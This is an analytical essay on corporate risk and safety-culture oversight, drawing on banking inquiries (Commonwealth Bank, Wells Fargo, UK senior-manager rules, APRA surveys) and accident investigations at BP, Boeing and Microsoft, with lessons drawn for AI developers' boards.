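The panel's remedies are specific enough for any company to copy. The manager who owns a critical audit finding should explain it to the committee in person, and the committee should review any request for more time. It should treat repeated findings especially severely, because someone may have closed the issue knowing it wasn't fixed. An AI developer's board could apply all three rules to security gaps or failed safety tests without measuring culture.

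The diagnosis calls for some caution, though, because the panel set out to explain known failures at a single bank, and a bank with the same habits but no scandal would not have had an inquiry. APRA partly filled this gap by asking the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves (Mitchell, 2019, *Financial sector rife with 'complacency' and poor culture*). APRA concluded that the weaknesses were "not unique to CBA". That could mean that the other firms were in danger too, or that these habits are so common that they explain little about why one bank got into trouble. In 2020 Westpac, another of the largest banks, agreed to pay A$1.3 billion over its own money-laundering failures. This favours the first reading, but one more case is not enough to settle the question.

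### How the extra capital came off

APRA responded to the inquiry in May 2018 by adding A$1 billion to Commonwealth Bank's capital requirement. Unlike a fine, this let the bank keep the money, but it had to fund more of its business from shareholders, which costs more than borrowing. If the difference is 5 percentage points a year (an assumed figure), A$1 billion costs an extra A$50 million annually. The bank was then earning more than A$9 billion a year, so the embarrassment probably hurt it more than the expense.

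The bank gave APRA a legally enforceable promise to carry out all 35 of the panel's recommendations. It appointed the consulting firm Promontory as an outside reviewer to report on progress every quarter. In November 2020 APRA (2020) halved the add-on, citing Promontory's latest report and its own checks, but warned that substantial work remained before the improvements took hold across the bank. By September 2021 Promontory had assessed every milestone as complete and effective. According to Kavanagh, in *CBA completes remedial action plan*, Promontory found that directors and executives had improved how they oversaw and challenged these risks, and that it was clearer who was responsible for each risk.

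APRA still waited another year before removing the last A$500 million on 30 September 2022. According to APRA (2022), it first did validation work to ensure that the changes were sustainable and well embedded.

APRA removed the add-on because the bank had finished its plan and two outside bodies had checked the work. Their checks are better evidence than the bank's own word, and the extra year guarded against short-lived improvement. But APRA's announcements contain no before-and-after measure of results, such as how long critical audit findings stayed open in 2016 and in 2022, or how many came back after managers had declared them fixed. One of the bank's original problems was closing issues too early, and a count of completed milestones could likewise include work marked complete too early.

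ANZ, another large Australian bank, shows that extra capital does not repair a culture by itself. In 2019, APRA required ANZ to hold an additional A$500 million in capital. Five years later serious problems emerged in its markets business, and APRA raised the add-on to A$750 million and then, in 2025, to A$1 billion. APRA complained that a reactive risk culture and weak controls had persisted despite years of reviews (FX News Group, *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ*). FST Media reported that an independent review found some improvement in the markets business, but also root causes that had let the shortcomings persist. Westpac, by contrast, completed its programme, and APRA removed the last of its add-on in October 2025 (APRA, 2025). Since the two banks had the same regulator and similar penalties, the difference in results was probably due mainly to something inside the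 banks.

### Wells Fargo: what the board heard, and when

Most directors at Commonwealth Bank did not ask for the reports that contained the bad news. Managers at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, gave directors a number that was far too low.

Under the bank's written values, employees were supposed to do what was right for customers. But managers pressed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, with the slogan of eight per household. Staff who missed their sales goals risked losing their jobs, and thousands opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Training and ethics rules forbade this, but employees could see every week that managers enforced the sales goals rather than the written values.

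The bank's independent directors commissioned an investigation, published in April 2017, that traced the problem back to at least 2002. By 2004, internal investigators had counted 63 cases of staff gaming the goals in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. They suggested that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, but it kept them for another 12 years.

Board papers first listed sales practices as a noteworthy risk in February 2014, a few months after the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the pressure on branch staff. Over the following year, managers assured the board they were dealing with it. In May 2015, after the city of Los Angeles sued, the risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed about 230 people. Directors learned the real figure, about 5,300 over roughly five years, from the bank's September 2016 settlements with the city and federal regulators.

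The directors who commissioned this account had an interest in blaming management, and nothing in it shows that they were blameless. Once a newspaper had described the practice, any director could have asked for the number of dismissals by year and region, and insisted that someone outside the branch business count them. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank, also held the board responsible. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until its governance improved, and it kept the cap in place until June 2025. A limit on growth costs a large bank far more than A$50 million a year, yet Wells Fargo still took seven years to make the required improvements.

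Dismissals can also make a response look firmer than it is. The bank had fired thousands of people for breaking the rules but kept the goals that made breaking them so tempting. A board that sees many disciplinary cases should ask what those employees were trying to achieve.

### Making named managers answer: the British regime

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It argued that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since March 2016 and is the most thorough attempt to enforce risk ownership.

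The most senior managers need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. A named person must be responsible for certain areas, including the firm's culture and its arrangements for whistleblowers. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager only if he or she failed to take reasonable steps. The firm must also certify each year that a second tier of staff, who could do serious harm in their jobs, are fit for their roles.

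The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and insurers, reviewed the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after four years. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on supervisors, interviews and a survey of 140 firms and their senior managers. About 95% of the firms reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, and 94% of the managers agreed that behaviour had improved. The more objective evidence was weaker. Firms were cutting executives' pay after bad events, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Firms also made little use of the procedure for notifying regulators of misconduct.

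The survey's main weakness is that a regulator was asking firms it supervises, and managers it approves, whether its rules had improved them. There was also no comparison group, because the regime reached all banks at once. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered under 10% of the firms in the regime, but sample size is a lesser problem. If the 120 firms Reid counts had been drawn at random from 1,500, the margin of error on a 95% result would be only about 4 points.

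In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and large numbers of them could not reach their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the main supplier was ready. The decision to move customers to the new system closely resembles a technology company's decision to launch. The written allocation of duties meant that the regulator did not have to work out who was responsible for checking, but a fine that comes five years later does little to influence a manager facing an imminent deadline.

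The government plans to keep the system of named senior managers but cut much of the procedure around it. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove certification from statute, let firms simply notify regulators of some senior appointments, and halve the regime's overall burden. Several respondents said certification had become a formality, while a small minority said it spreads accountability below the top tier. Most of those consulted bear the cost of the rules or represent firms that do, and the Treasury does not compare misconduct with and without certification.

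In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) puts the estimated saving from all the proposals at £229.9 million a year. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could slip through where firms only have to notify the regulator. The regime's history suggests that a company designing its own scheme could start with a short list of named owners for the worst risks and leave out annual certificates for thousands of people.

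### Repeated surveys across an industry

APRA tried its survey on ten insurers in early 2021 and then on 18 banks. By late 2022 it had invited more than 230,000 employees at 61 firms to take it. To catch people who clicked without reading, the survey included a question with an obviously correct answer.

| Group | Response rate | Failed the attention check | Staff who answered and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
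| 10 insurers, March–April 2021 | 62% | 20% | about 50% |
| 5 largest banks, October–December 2021 | 42% | 6% | about 39% |
| 13 other banks, same months | 59% | 7% | about 55% |

The last column is the product of the averages and is approximate. The 20% failure rate understates how many people were not reading, because some who click at random pick the right answer. If the question had five options, a fifth of the random clickers would pass, so about 25% of respondents were not reading. A company whose pulse survey has no such question would not detect them.

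In the bank results in APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* (2022), as in the Macquarie surveys, more senior people had a more positive view of risk culture. Executives scored 8 points higher than staff without management duties on whether people feel safe to speak up. Three quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Technology employees were the least sure which risks they had to manage.

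APRA also reports that, at most banks, low scores often appeared in areas where its supervisors had already found problems. This is encouraging because it checks the survey answers against an outside judgement, but APRA published no figures on how closely the two matched. The evidence would be more convincing if the supervisors had written down where they expected low scores before seeing the results.

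These findings do not yet show a trend. APRA wanted to build a series over time, but as of November 2022 it had not decided when to repeat the survey.

In Britain, the Banking Standards Board, which banks funded to raise standards in their industry, surveyed staff at its member firms every year from 2016 on matters such as honesty, openness and accountability. Scores improved between the first year and the second, then barely moved for the next two. The firms may have fixed the easy problems first, and the attention that came with a new survey may also have raised the early scores. The membership also changed a little from year to year. The results therefore don't show whether behaviour stopped improving or the survey failed to detect further improvement. The board later became the Financial Services Culture Board and closed in 2023, which ended the series.

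### Can anyone supervise something so vague?

Many bankers, and some supervisors, doubt that public officials should be judging culture at all. *Supervisors on Supervision*, a 2026 stocktake of their views by Starling Insights, quotes current and former officials and others without naming them. Starling sells services for managing culture risk. One person quoted calls culture a "woolly mammoth" that is hard to define. Another points out that supervisors who cannot describe a good culture look for evidence of a bad one, and that firms respond with window-dressing. Several repeat the complaint that culture comes up only after a disaster. There is also a political objection that supervisors who talk about integrity and inclusion seem to be imposing values, which invites the charge of ideology.

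Most of those who replied would drop the word "culture" but continue the assessments. One participant prefers to talk about incentives, arguing that they drive behaviour and that culture is the result. Another, who worked at FINRA, which oversees American brokers, wanted to know how firms discussed new opportunities, held people to account and responded when things went wrong, especially when their most successful people were involved. Supervisors can answer such questions from records and interviews.

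Starling has a commercial interest here, because it sells tools for measuring culture and participants repeatedly complain that supervisors lack good ones. Still, the document covers the critics' views at length, and the cases partly support their argument. The useful findings at Commonwealth Bank concerned who had read an audit report and who had let a deadline slip. Two inspectors could check those facts and agree. They would be much less likely to agree on a grade for the bank's overall culture, and a bank could reasonably resent being held to one.

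The European Central Bank has moved some way towards the critics. After receiving over 1,000 comments, it decided to replace its draft guide with a report on good practices. Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the bank's supervisory board, writes in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* that a departure from guidance should not in itself trigger a reaction. Supervisors should discuss the underlying risk instead, and a bank may comply fully with the law without following any of the listed practices. Banks therefore have much less reason to treat the practices as a checklist. But a complacent board can also dismiss an inspector's criticism more easily, because the inspector will now have to show in each case what harm its practice could do. Elderson insists that the commitment to good governance has not weakened, because bad governance is often the earliest and most reliable sign of trouble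 at a bank. If so, supervisors who wait for losses before pressing a bank to improve its governance will usually act too late.

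## What accident investigations found at BP and Boeing

After an accident, investigators can read the company's emails, audits and staff surveys, which outsiders rarely see. They can therefore check whether a survey or board report contained a warning and how managers responded. At BP, a survey produced a strong warning two months before an explosion, and it reached senior executives. Boeing had set up most of the usual measures before its accident but could not show that they worked.

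### A survey two months before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a 170-foot tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents.

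The documents included a staff survey. The plant manager, Don Parus, had commissioned it after a fatal accident in September 2004 to learn the "brutal facts" about attitudes at the site, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. The Telos Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people and reported in January 2005. Workers ranked making money as management's top priority and people as its lowest. They blamed accidents on production pressure, lack of time and understaffing, and many feared a catastrophe. The consultants told managers they had never seen such "intensity of worry" among the people closest to the equipment.

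Parus accepted the report's findings and took responsibility for them, and in February the refinery's managers presented them to two of BP's senior refining executives. The difficulty was money, because the executives' division had ordered a 25% budget cut for 2005 and Parus had got it reduced by less than half. In the February presentation, the managers asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget, about 4% of the more than $1 billion in profit that the refinery had made in 2004. In a message to the plant's supervisors on 17 March, six days before the explosion, Parus summarised the survey and said that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever.

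The survey identified the risks, but Parus, who was responsible for them, did not control the budget for fixing them. The consultants also noticed that injuries counted against a manager immediately, while a neglected pipe might not fail until someone else was in charge. The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers at the refinery since 1997. Making managers responsible for a risk gives them little reason to spend money on it now if they expect to leave before it causes harm.

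It's less clear that acting on the survey would have prevented this explosion. Two months was too short to renew an old refinery, and the survey findings quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board do not single out the tower or its vent stack. The engineering records were more specific. The stack had previously released flammable material eight times, and only two of those releases led to a safety investigation. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Managers also knew before the restart that three instruments on the unit were faulty. They could learn from the survey that staff were afraid, but they needed the engineering records to learn which equipment to fix first.

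### How a good injury rate hid a dangerous plant

Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP measured and rewarded personal safety and mostly assumed that process safety would follow.

At Texas City, the injury rate improved while process safety got worse. In July 2004 the site reported its best ever injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. But leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the share of process safety tasks completed fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process safety manager said this share had dropped since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict such a drop. However, the earlier 95% may have been overstated, because a bonus also rewards people for recording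 tasks as complete when they aren't.

The injury rate could also improve in a year when more workers died. The rate is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in a year, and BP counted a death as one injury. Suppose a site with 2,000 full-time workers has 20 injuries and no deaths one year, then 16 injuries and three deaths the next. Its rate falls from 1.0 to 0.95.

Three workers died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2004, but BP still raised the site's bonuses. The safety chief of BP's refining business said executives had considered stepping in further but held back because the injury rate had improved. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on a count of everyday product faults, which may fall while the chance of a severe failure rises.

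Executives also had findings from their own auditors, but focused on the part that concerned workers. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors summarised reviews of 35 business units. The most common problem, found in 28 of them, was leadership and accountability. The head of refining responded by telling managers to focus on compliance with safety rules, and the Texas City refinery stepped up punishment for breaking them. A year later the refinery's business plan listed among its main safety risks that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences. The crackdown is unlikely to have reduced that fear, though it may not have caused it.

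### What reached BP's board

BP also paid for a wider review of its five American refineries, at the urging of the Chemical Safety Board. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker, visited all five and surveyed their workers.

The panel found that BP combined its figures as they moved up the company, so the division that ran refining could not see results for individual refineries. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, safety reports to BP's executives and board did not mention Texas City's three major accidents of 2004. No director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, so none was well placed to notice what was missing.

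From 1999 to 2005, management's annual reports to a committee of BP's board described process safety risks and proposed actions to address them. The Baker Panel thought that BP had no effective way of checking whether these actions worked, and that there was a "substantial gulf" between the company's actual performance and its perception of that performance. A board that hears about plans but not their results will tend to think that things are improving.

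The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired process safety at BP, but the Baker Panel said it had too little information to tell whether the company ever intentionally withheld safety spending to save money. Both findings can be right, because a cut can do damage that nobody intended. The panel also had a narrower job, because its charter excluded assigning blame and looking for the causes of the explosion.

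It recommended that BP adopt leading and lagging indicators for process safety, and that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) reports that 25 of its own 26 recommendations over Texas City were closed by March 2025.

### The survey on the Deepwater Horizon

The survey at Texas City was alarming, but a similar one five years later on the Deepwater Horizon was much easier to misread. BP had hired the drilling rig from its owner, Transocean. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the rig and killed 11 people. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

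Lloyd's Register, a firm that inspects and certifies ships and rigs, had surveyed the crew in mid-March at Transocean's request. According to the 2011 report of the national commission that investigated the disaster, 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% thought there were not always enough people to do the work safely. Yet the reviewers judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. That assessment would have given managers little reason to send help to this rig before any other.

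The 46% means little without knowing what crews say on rigs that never have a blowout, even though it looks damning in hindsight. The survey question was also about colleagues, so many of those answers could have been about one frightened person whom everyone knew.

### Boeing before the door plug

After two 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, to appoint a panel of experts to review Boeing. The panel started work in March 2023, before the later accident that made its review famous, and finished in February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

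The experts used seven surveys that Boeing and two trade unions had already carried out, rather than running their own, and sorted the answers into positive and negative. They also read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which is unlikely to have encouraged frankness.

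The panel's main finding on culture at Boeing was a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else. Some of the evidence for it is weak. The panel found that many employees did not know the five components of the safety culture model Boeing had adopted. But a mechanic can work carefully without being able to explain "informed culture", and the panel noted that some employees could point to daily activities that fitted parts of the model.

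Employees doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's reporting portal, would keep them anonymous, and most preferred to take concerns to their manager. The panel could not confirm that managers recorded or resolved these concerns systematically. The managers who investigated a concern could also be the ones who decided pay and promotion in that part of the company. Employees who filed a report did not always learn the outcome.

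The published findings include no survey scores, so outsiders cannot tell how wide the gap is between executives' and staff's answers. The panel's confidentiality agreement barred it from publishing Boeing's proprietary information. Executives also gave more positive answers than their staff in APRA's survey of Australian banks, so a gap of this kind is normal. It would be useful to know whether Boeing's was unusually large.

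Boeing is a hard case for anyone who recommends the four measures because it already had several of them. After the crashes, the board created a permanent safety committee, and the company opened Speak Up, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and built a dashboard of safety indicators. The FAA's panel found that few employees, and not all managers, knew about the dashboard. Boeing counted how many people had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. The panel also asked for measures of how well the company's reforms had worked for the employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the regulator's behalf, and Boeing supplied none.

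Executives' pay was only a weak signal that safety mattered. Product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus awards for 2022, and a separate long-term scheme required them to complete a safety course. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, weaker rewards for output might have done more for safety than a larger safety bonus would have.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of a new 737 Max about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills an unused exit. The pilots landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that hold the plug in place.

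The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the separation to the factory. Workers opened the plug so that others could repair rivets next to it. Boeing's instructions required a record of the removal, which would have listed the inspections needed to confirm that everything was back in place, but nobody made one. Someone closed the plug without its bolts, no inspector checked it, and no staff member told investigators who had opened it.

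People at Boeing had repeatedly failed to follow this instruction for at least ten years. The company had made corrections and the FAA had accepted them, but the problems continued. Commonwealth Bank's three red reports followed the same pattern. In both companies someone had identified and recorded the fault, and the useful question for a board was how many times it had recurred. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* adds that Boeing's safety management system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and did not identify such risks in advance.

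As at Texas City, the findings about culture were too general to show where the danger was. The panel raised broad concerns about reporting and trust but did not identify door plugs as a risk. Ten years of compliance records at least pointed to the removal of parts as a problem.

### Six indicators and their results

The FAA limited production of the 737 Max to 38 a month and told Boeing to write a plan. The FAA (2024) said the plan was needed to reset the company's safety culture and address the findings of the expert panel and a special audit. Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA's administrator said Boeing had accepted the panel's recommendations. The FAA also agreed with all 53 recommendations, and in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) it committed to tracking each one to completion.

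The plan included six indicators, which Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- parts shortages per day
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves final assembly
- quality faults per aircraft that inspectors missed earlier and found shortly before delivery

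Senior FAA officials agreed to review the figures with Boeing every week but set no numerical targets for lifting the production limit, the Irish Times reported in *Boeing vows to improve training and eliminate defects in FAA plan* (2024). Without targets, Boeing had less reason to manipulate any single number, but outsiders had no standard for judging the FAA's decision to raise the limit to 42 planes a month in October 2025.

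All six indicators measure production, and none measures whether staff would report a problem. They are relevant to the failure, since workers opened the door plug to allow rework. But they depend on records, and nobody recorded the plug's removal. Boeing has since started random audits of documented removals, which will miss any that nobody documented. The company says it has also halved the length of the removal instructions, which addresses the cause more directly.

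According to Boeing figures updated in July 2026, defects in 737 fuselage assembly are on average 40% below their 2025 level, and unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory has halved since March 2024. Boeing credits the fall in defects to more inspection points and a new approval step. These changes are welcome, but they could work even if staff trust management no more than before. The company has also changed Speak Up to protect confidentiality better and to tell people what happened to their reports. It says that a rising share of the staff who act for the regulator feel free from interference, but gives no percentage. Its list of results has no figure for the gap between senior management and other staff.

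In late 2024 the FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, acknowledged progress on the plan but said Boeing truly needed "a fundamental cultural shift", according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Repeating one of the seven surveys with the same questions and publishing the results by staff rank would be a better test of that shift than production figures, which can't show whether it has happened.

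### What a disaster can and cannot prove

Accident investigators know the outcome of the events they study, and this affects what they see. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned the outcome of an event thought it had been more likely all along, and were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In 1991 Robert Caplan and two colleagues gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the harm was temporary and others that it was permanent. The care was identical, but the share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

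Accident investigators often describe a disaster as inevitable or its causes as obvious. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) reports that the chair of the Chemical Safety Board called the Texas City explosion avoidable but also an "inevitable result". According to CBS News, the NTSB's chair said that the deficiencies behind the door plug accident "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA. That may be true, but in the five years before the explosion, operators at Texas City had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of startups, and none of those startups ended in disaster. Operators at the time could easily have taken this record as proof that the practice was safe, even though an investigator would see it as a series of warnings.

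Investigators also seldom visit plants that have not had an accident. Suppose five out of 100 refineries have a disaster, and investigators find a poor culture at four of the five. To judge whether poor culture is linked to higher risk, they would need to know how common it is at the other 95.

| | If 40 of the 100 have a poor culture | If 80 of the 100 have a poor culture |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters where culture is poor | 4 in 40 (10%) | 4 in 80 (5%) |
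| Disasters elsewhere | 1 in 60 (1.7%) | 1 in 20 (5%) |
| Extra risk from a poor culture | Six times the risk | None |

The Baker Panel found instances of complacency and of tolerance for serious departures from safe practice at all five of BP's American refineries, though only Texas City had suffered an explosion on the scale of the one in 2005. Such weaknesses therefore look common, which makes them less useful for predicting where a disaster will happen. Trust between management and workers did vary. The panel found it was good at Cherry Point and Carson and poor at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting. In September 2022 a fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers. A single fire 15 years after the panel's report is very weak evidence that poor trust predicts accidents, but the panel did make its assessment before the fire.

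"Poor culture" can also become a name for whatever went wrong. If the explosion is the evidence that BP's culture was broken, the broken culture cannot also explain the explosion. The NTSB mostly avoids this circular reasoning. In its statement of probable cause, it blames Boeing's training, guidance and oversight and does not mention culture, although it does want Boeing to collect accurate, continuing data on its safety culture.

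The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which warned that if an investigation stops at the broken part and the person nearest to it, the company will repair the part, retrain the person and consider the problem solved. The board also cites the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who finds that someone in the organisation usually knew of the failures before a major accident, but that decision-makers either did not know or did not act. These are sound reasons to investigate management, but they don't establish that every weakness found there helped to cause the accident.

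Documents written before the accident are the better answer to the charge of hindsight. Two months before the Texas City explosion, the Telos consultants compared the refinery with other organisations they had seen and found it exceptional. The refinery's own business plan of 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, contained a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The Boeing evidence is mixed. The panel had been working for ten months when the door plug blew out, but it wrote its conclusions afterwards and admits that quality problems made public during its work amplified its concerns.

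These documents are only the ones that investigators had reason to look for. Other plants may have written plans with equally serious warnings and then had no serious accident that year. A regulator could test how well such warnings predict accidents by giving assessors the surveys and audits of several dozen plants up to a fixed date and asking them to rank the plants by risk, without telling them which plants later had a serious accident.

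## How Microsoft and Uber changed after safety failures

Federal investigators blamed company culture at Microsoft after hackers with links to the Chinese government broke into its customers' email in 2023, and at Uber after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both companies then adopted several of the four measures. The effect of those measures is hard to isolate because neither case has a control group and both companies changed their tools and budgets at about the same time. Microsoft has published much more about what it did than about whether its customers are safer, and Uber sold its self-driving unit before anyone could tell whether the changes had made it safer.

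### The email breach and the verdict on Microsoft

In 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They forged the digital tokens that let a user into an account, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a large cloud outage, and did not make an automatic system a priority. As a result, the old key still worked two years later. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in, with the help of a log for which Microsoft charged extra.

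The Board, which the US government had set up to review major cyber incidents, concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It gave seven reasons, some of which are better evidence about culture than others. One is that Microsoft's products matter so much to national security that the company must meet the highest standards, which is a reason to expect more of Microsoft but not evidence of how its people behave. Another is the series of avoidable errors that led to the breach. Inferring a bad culture from a bad outcome is circular reasoning, and accident investigators often make this mistake.

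Two of the other reasons are stronger. First, the Board spoke to rival cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, had reworked its identity system after hackers attacked it in 2009. The investigations of BP and Boeing did little comparison of this kind. Second, the Board found that Microsoft had made a decision that bad luck cannot explain. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. It soon found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but it did not correct the text until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

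The Board judged Microsoft by its decisions and controls, and reported no survey of what engineers expected to happen if they raised a problem. One former engineer's account partly fills that gap. *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) reports that the engineer warned colleagues in 2017 about a weakness that Russian hackers later used to break into American government agencies. According to the engineer, colleagues agreed that the problem was huge, but "everyone violently disagreed with me that we should move quickly to fix it." The engineer thought the company feared losing government business. Microsoft replied that protecting customers is always its highest priority. If the account is right, a better reporting channel would not have helped, because colleagues understood the warning but opposed fixing the flaw quickly.

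Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised.

### The Secure Future Initiative, part by part

Microsoft started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported, and enlarged it in May 2024. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft promised to put security ahead of all other features. Chief executive Satya Nadella told staff in a memo to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority.

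In 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief software architect and chairman, sent an email telling all employees that when new features compete with security, "we need to choose security". The Cyber Safety Review Board, which quotes the email, found that Microsoft had since drifted away from this principle. An instruction from the top was evidently not enough to keep the company committed to security for two decades.

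Seventeen days after the 2024 memo, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes regular screenshots of a user's computer so the user can search them later with AI. Security researchers showed that an intruder could read the stored record. Microsoft made the feature optional, withdrew it from the June 2024 launch of its new computers and released it widely only in April 2025. Delaying a headline AI product by ten months is the kind of sacrifice staff notice, but Microsoft had already announced the design publicly, and outsiders had to raise the alarm. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) later listed security as one of three core priorities, alongside quality and AI innovation. The company calls security non-negotiable, but three top priorities give an engineer less guidance than a single one would.

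Microsoft also changed executive pay. Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the breaches, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because of stock awards. Microsoft told Congress that a third of the individual part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity the following year. According to Fintool's *Satya Nadella*, the individual part had a 30% weight in the chief executive's bonus, and the whole bonus was $9.6 million, or 127% of target.

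Nadella's target bonus was about $7.5 million, and a tenth of it, $750,000, depended on security. The directors scored the individual part of the bonus at about 152% of target. If security got the same score, it earned him roughly $1.1 million, a little over 1% of his total pay of $96.5 million that year. The much larger stock award depended on results in cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox. A year later his pay fell to $90.6 million, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes to weaker Xbox revenue. That drop was about five times the estimated security payment. Linking pay to security may still matter as a public commitment, but the incentive is small next to the rewards for growth, which is the imbalance that incentive theory warns about.

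Since July 2024, security has been a "Core Priority" in every Microsoft employee's performance review, according to the company's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). Microsoft has not published how many people received a worse rating because of it, or whether managers who delayed a product for security reasons were better or worse off at the end of the year. Without this information, it's hard to know whether the priority changes employees' decisions.

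The fourth part, deputy security chiefs, comes closest to risk ownership. By September 2024 Microsoft had 13, covering areas such as AI, gaming and its Azure cloud business, and added three more functions in 2025. Each is accountable for one area. Those who cover an engineering division report into it, so they depend on the people whose launches they may need to stop.

The fifth part is reporting upwards. Senior leaders reviewed progress every week, and the board received an update every quarter. The deputies and the chief information security officer also meet as a council, which reports to the board on cyber risk. This reporting is more frequent and direct than what the directors of BP or Commonwealth Bank received before those companies' troubles. But outsiders don't know what is in the updates, or whether the directors have ever overruled a manager because of one.

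Some of the most useful changes did not depend on employees' attitudes. Microsoft observes that developers tend to work around security when it slows them down, much as the dairy workers jammed their doors open. It therefore tries to make the secure method the easiest one by providing ready-made templates and automatic checks. Developers may use these to save time, without necessarily becoming more careful.

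### What the progress reports measure

Microsoft has published four progress reports, in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Their figures describe quite different things.

| Kind of evidence | Figure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Over 99% of full-time staff completed mandatory training (July 2026) | The course is compulsory |
| Activity | Work equal to that of 35,000 full-time engineers (November 2025) | The company spent more money |
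| Opinion | Engineers' sentiment about security up 9 points since February 2024 (November 2025) | A low starting point, or easier tools |
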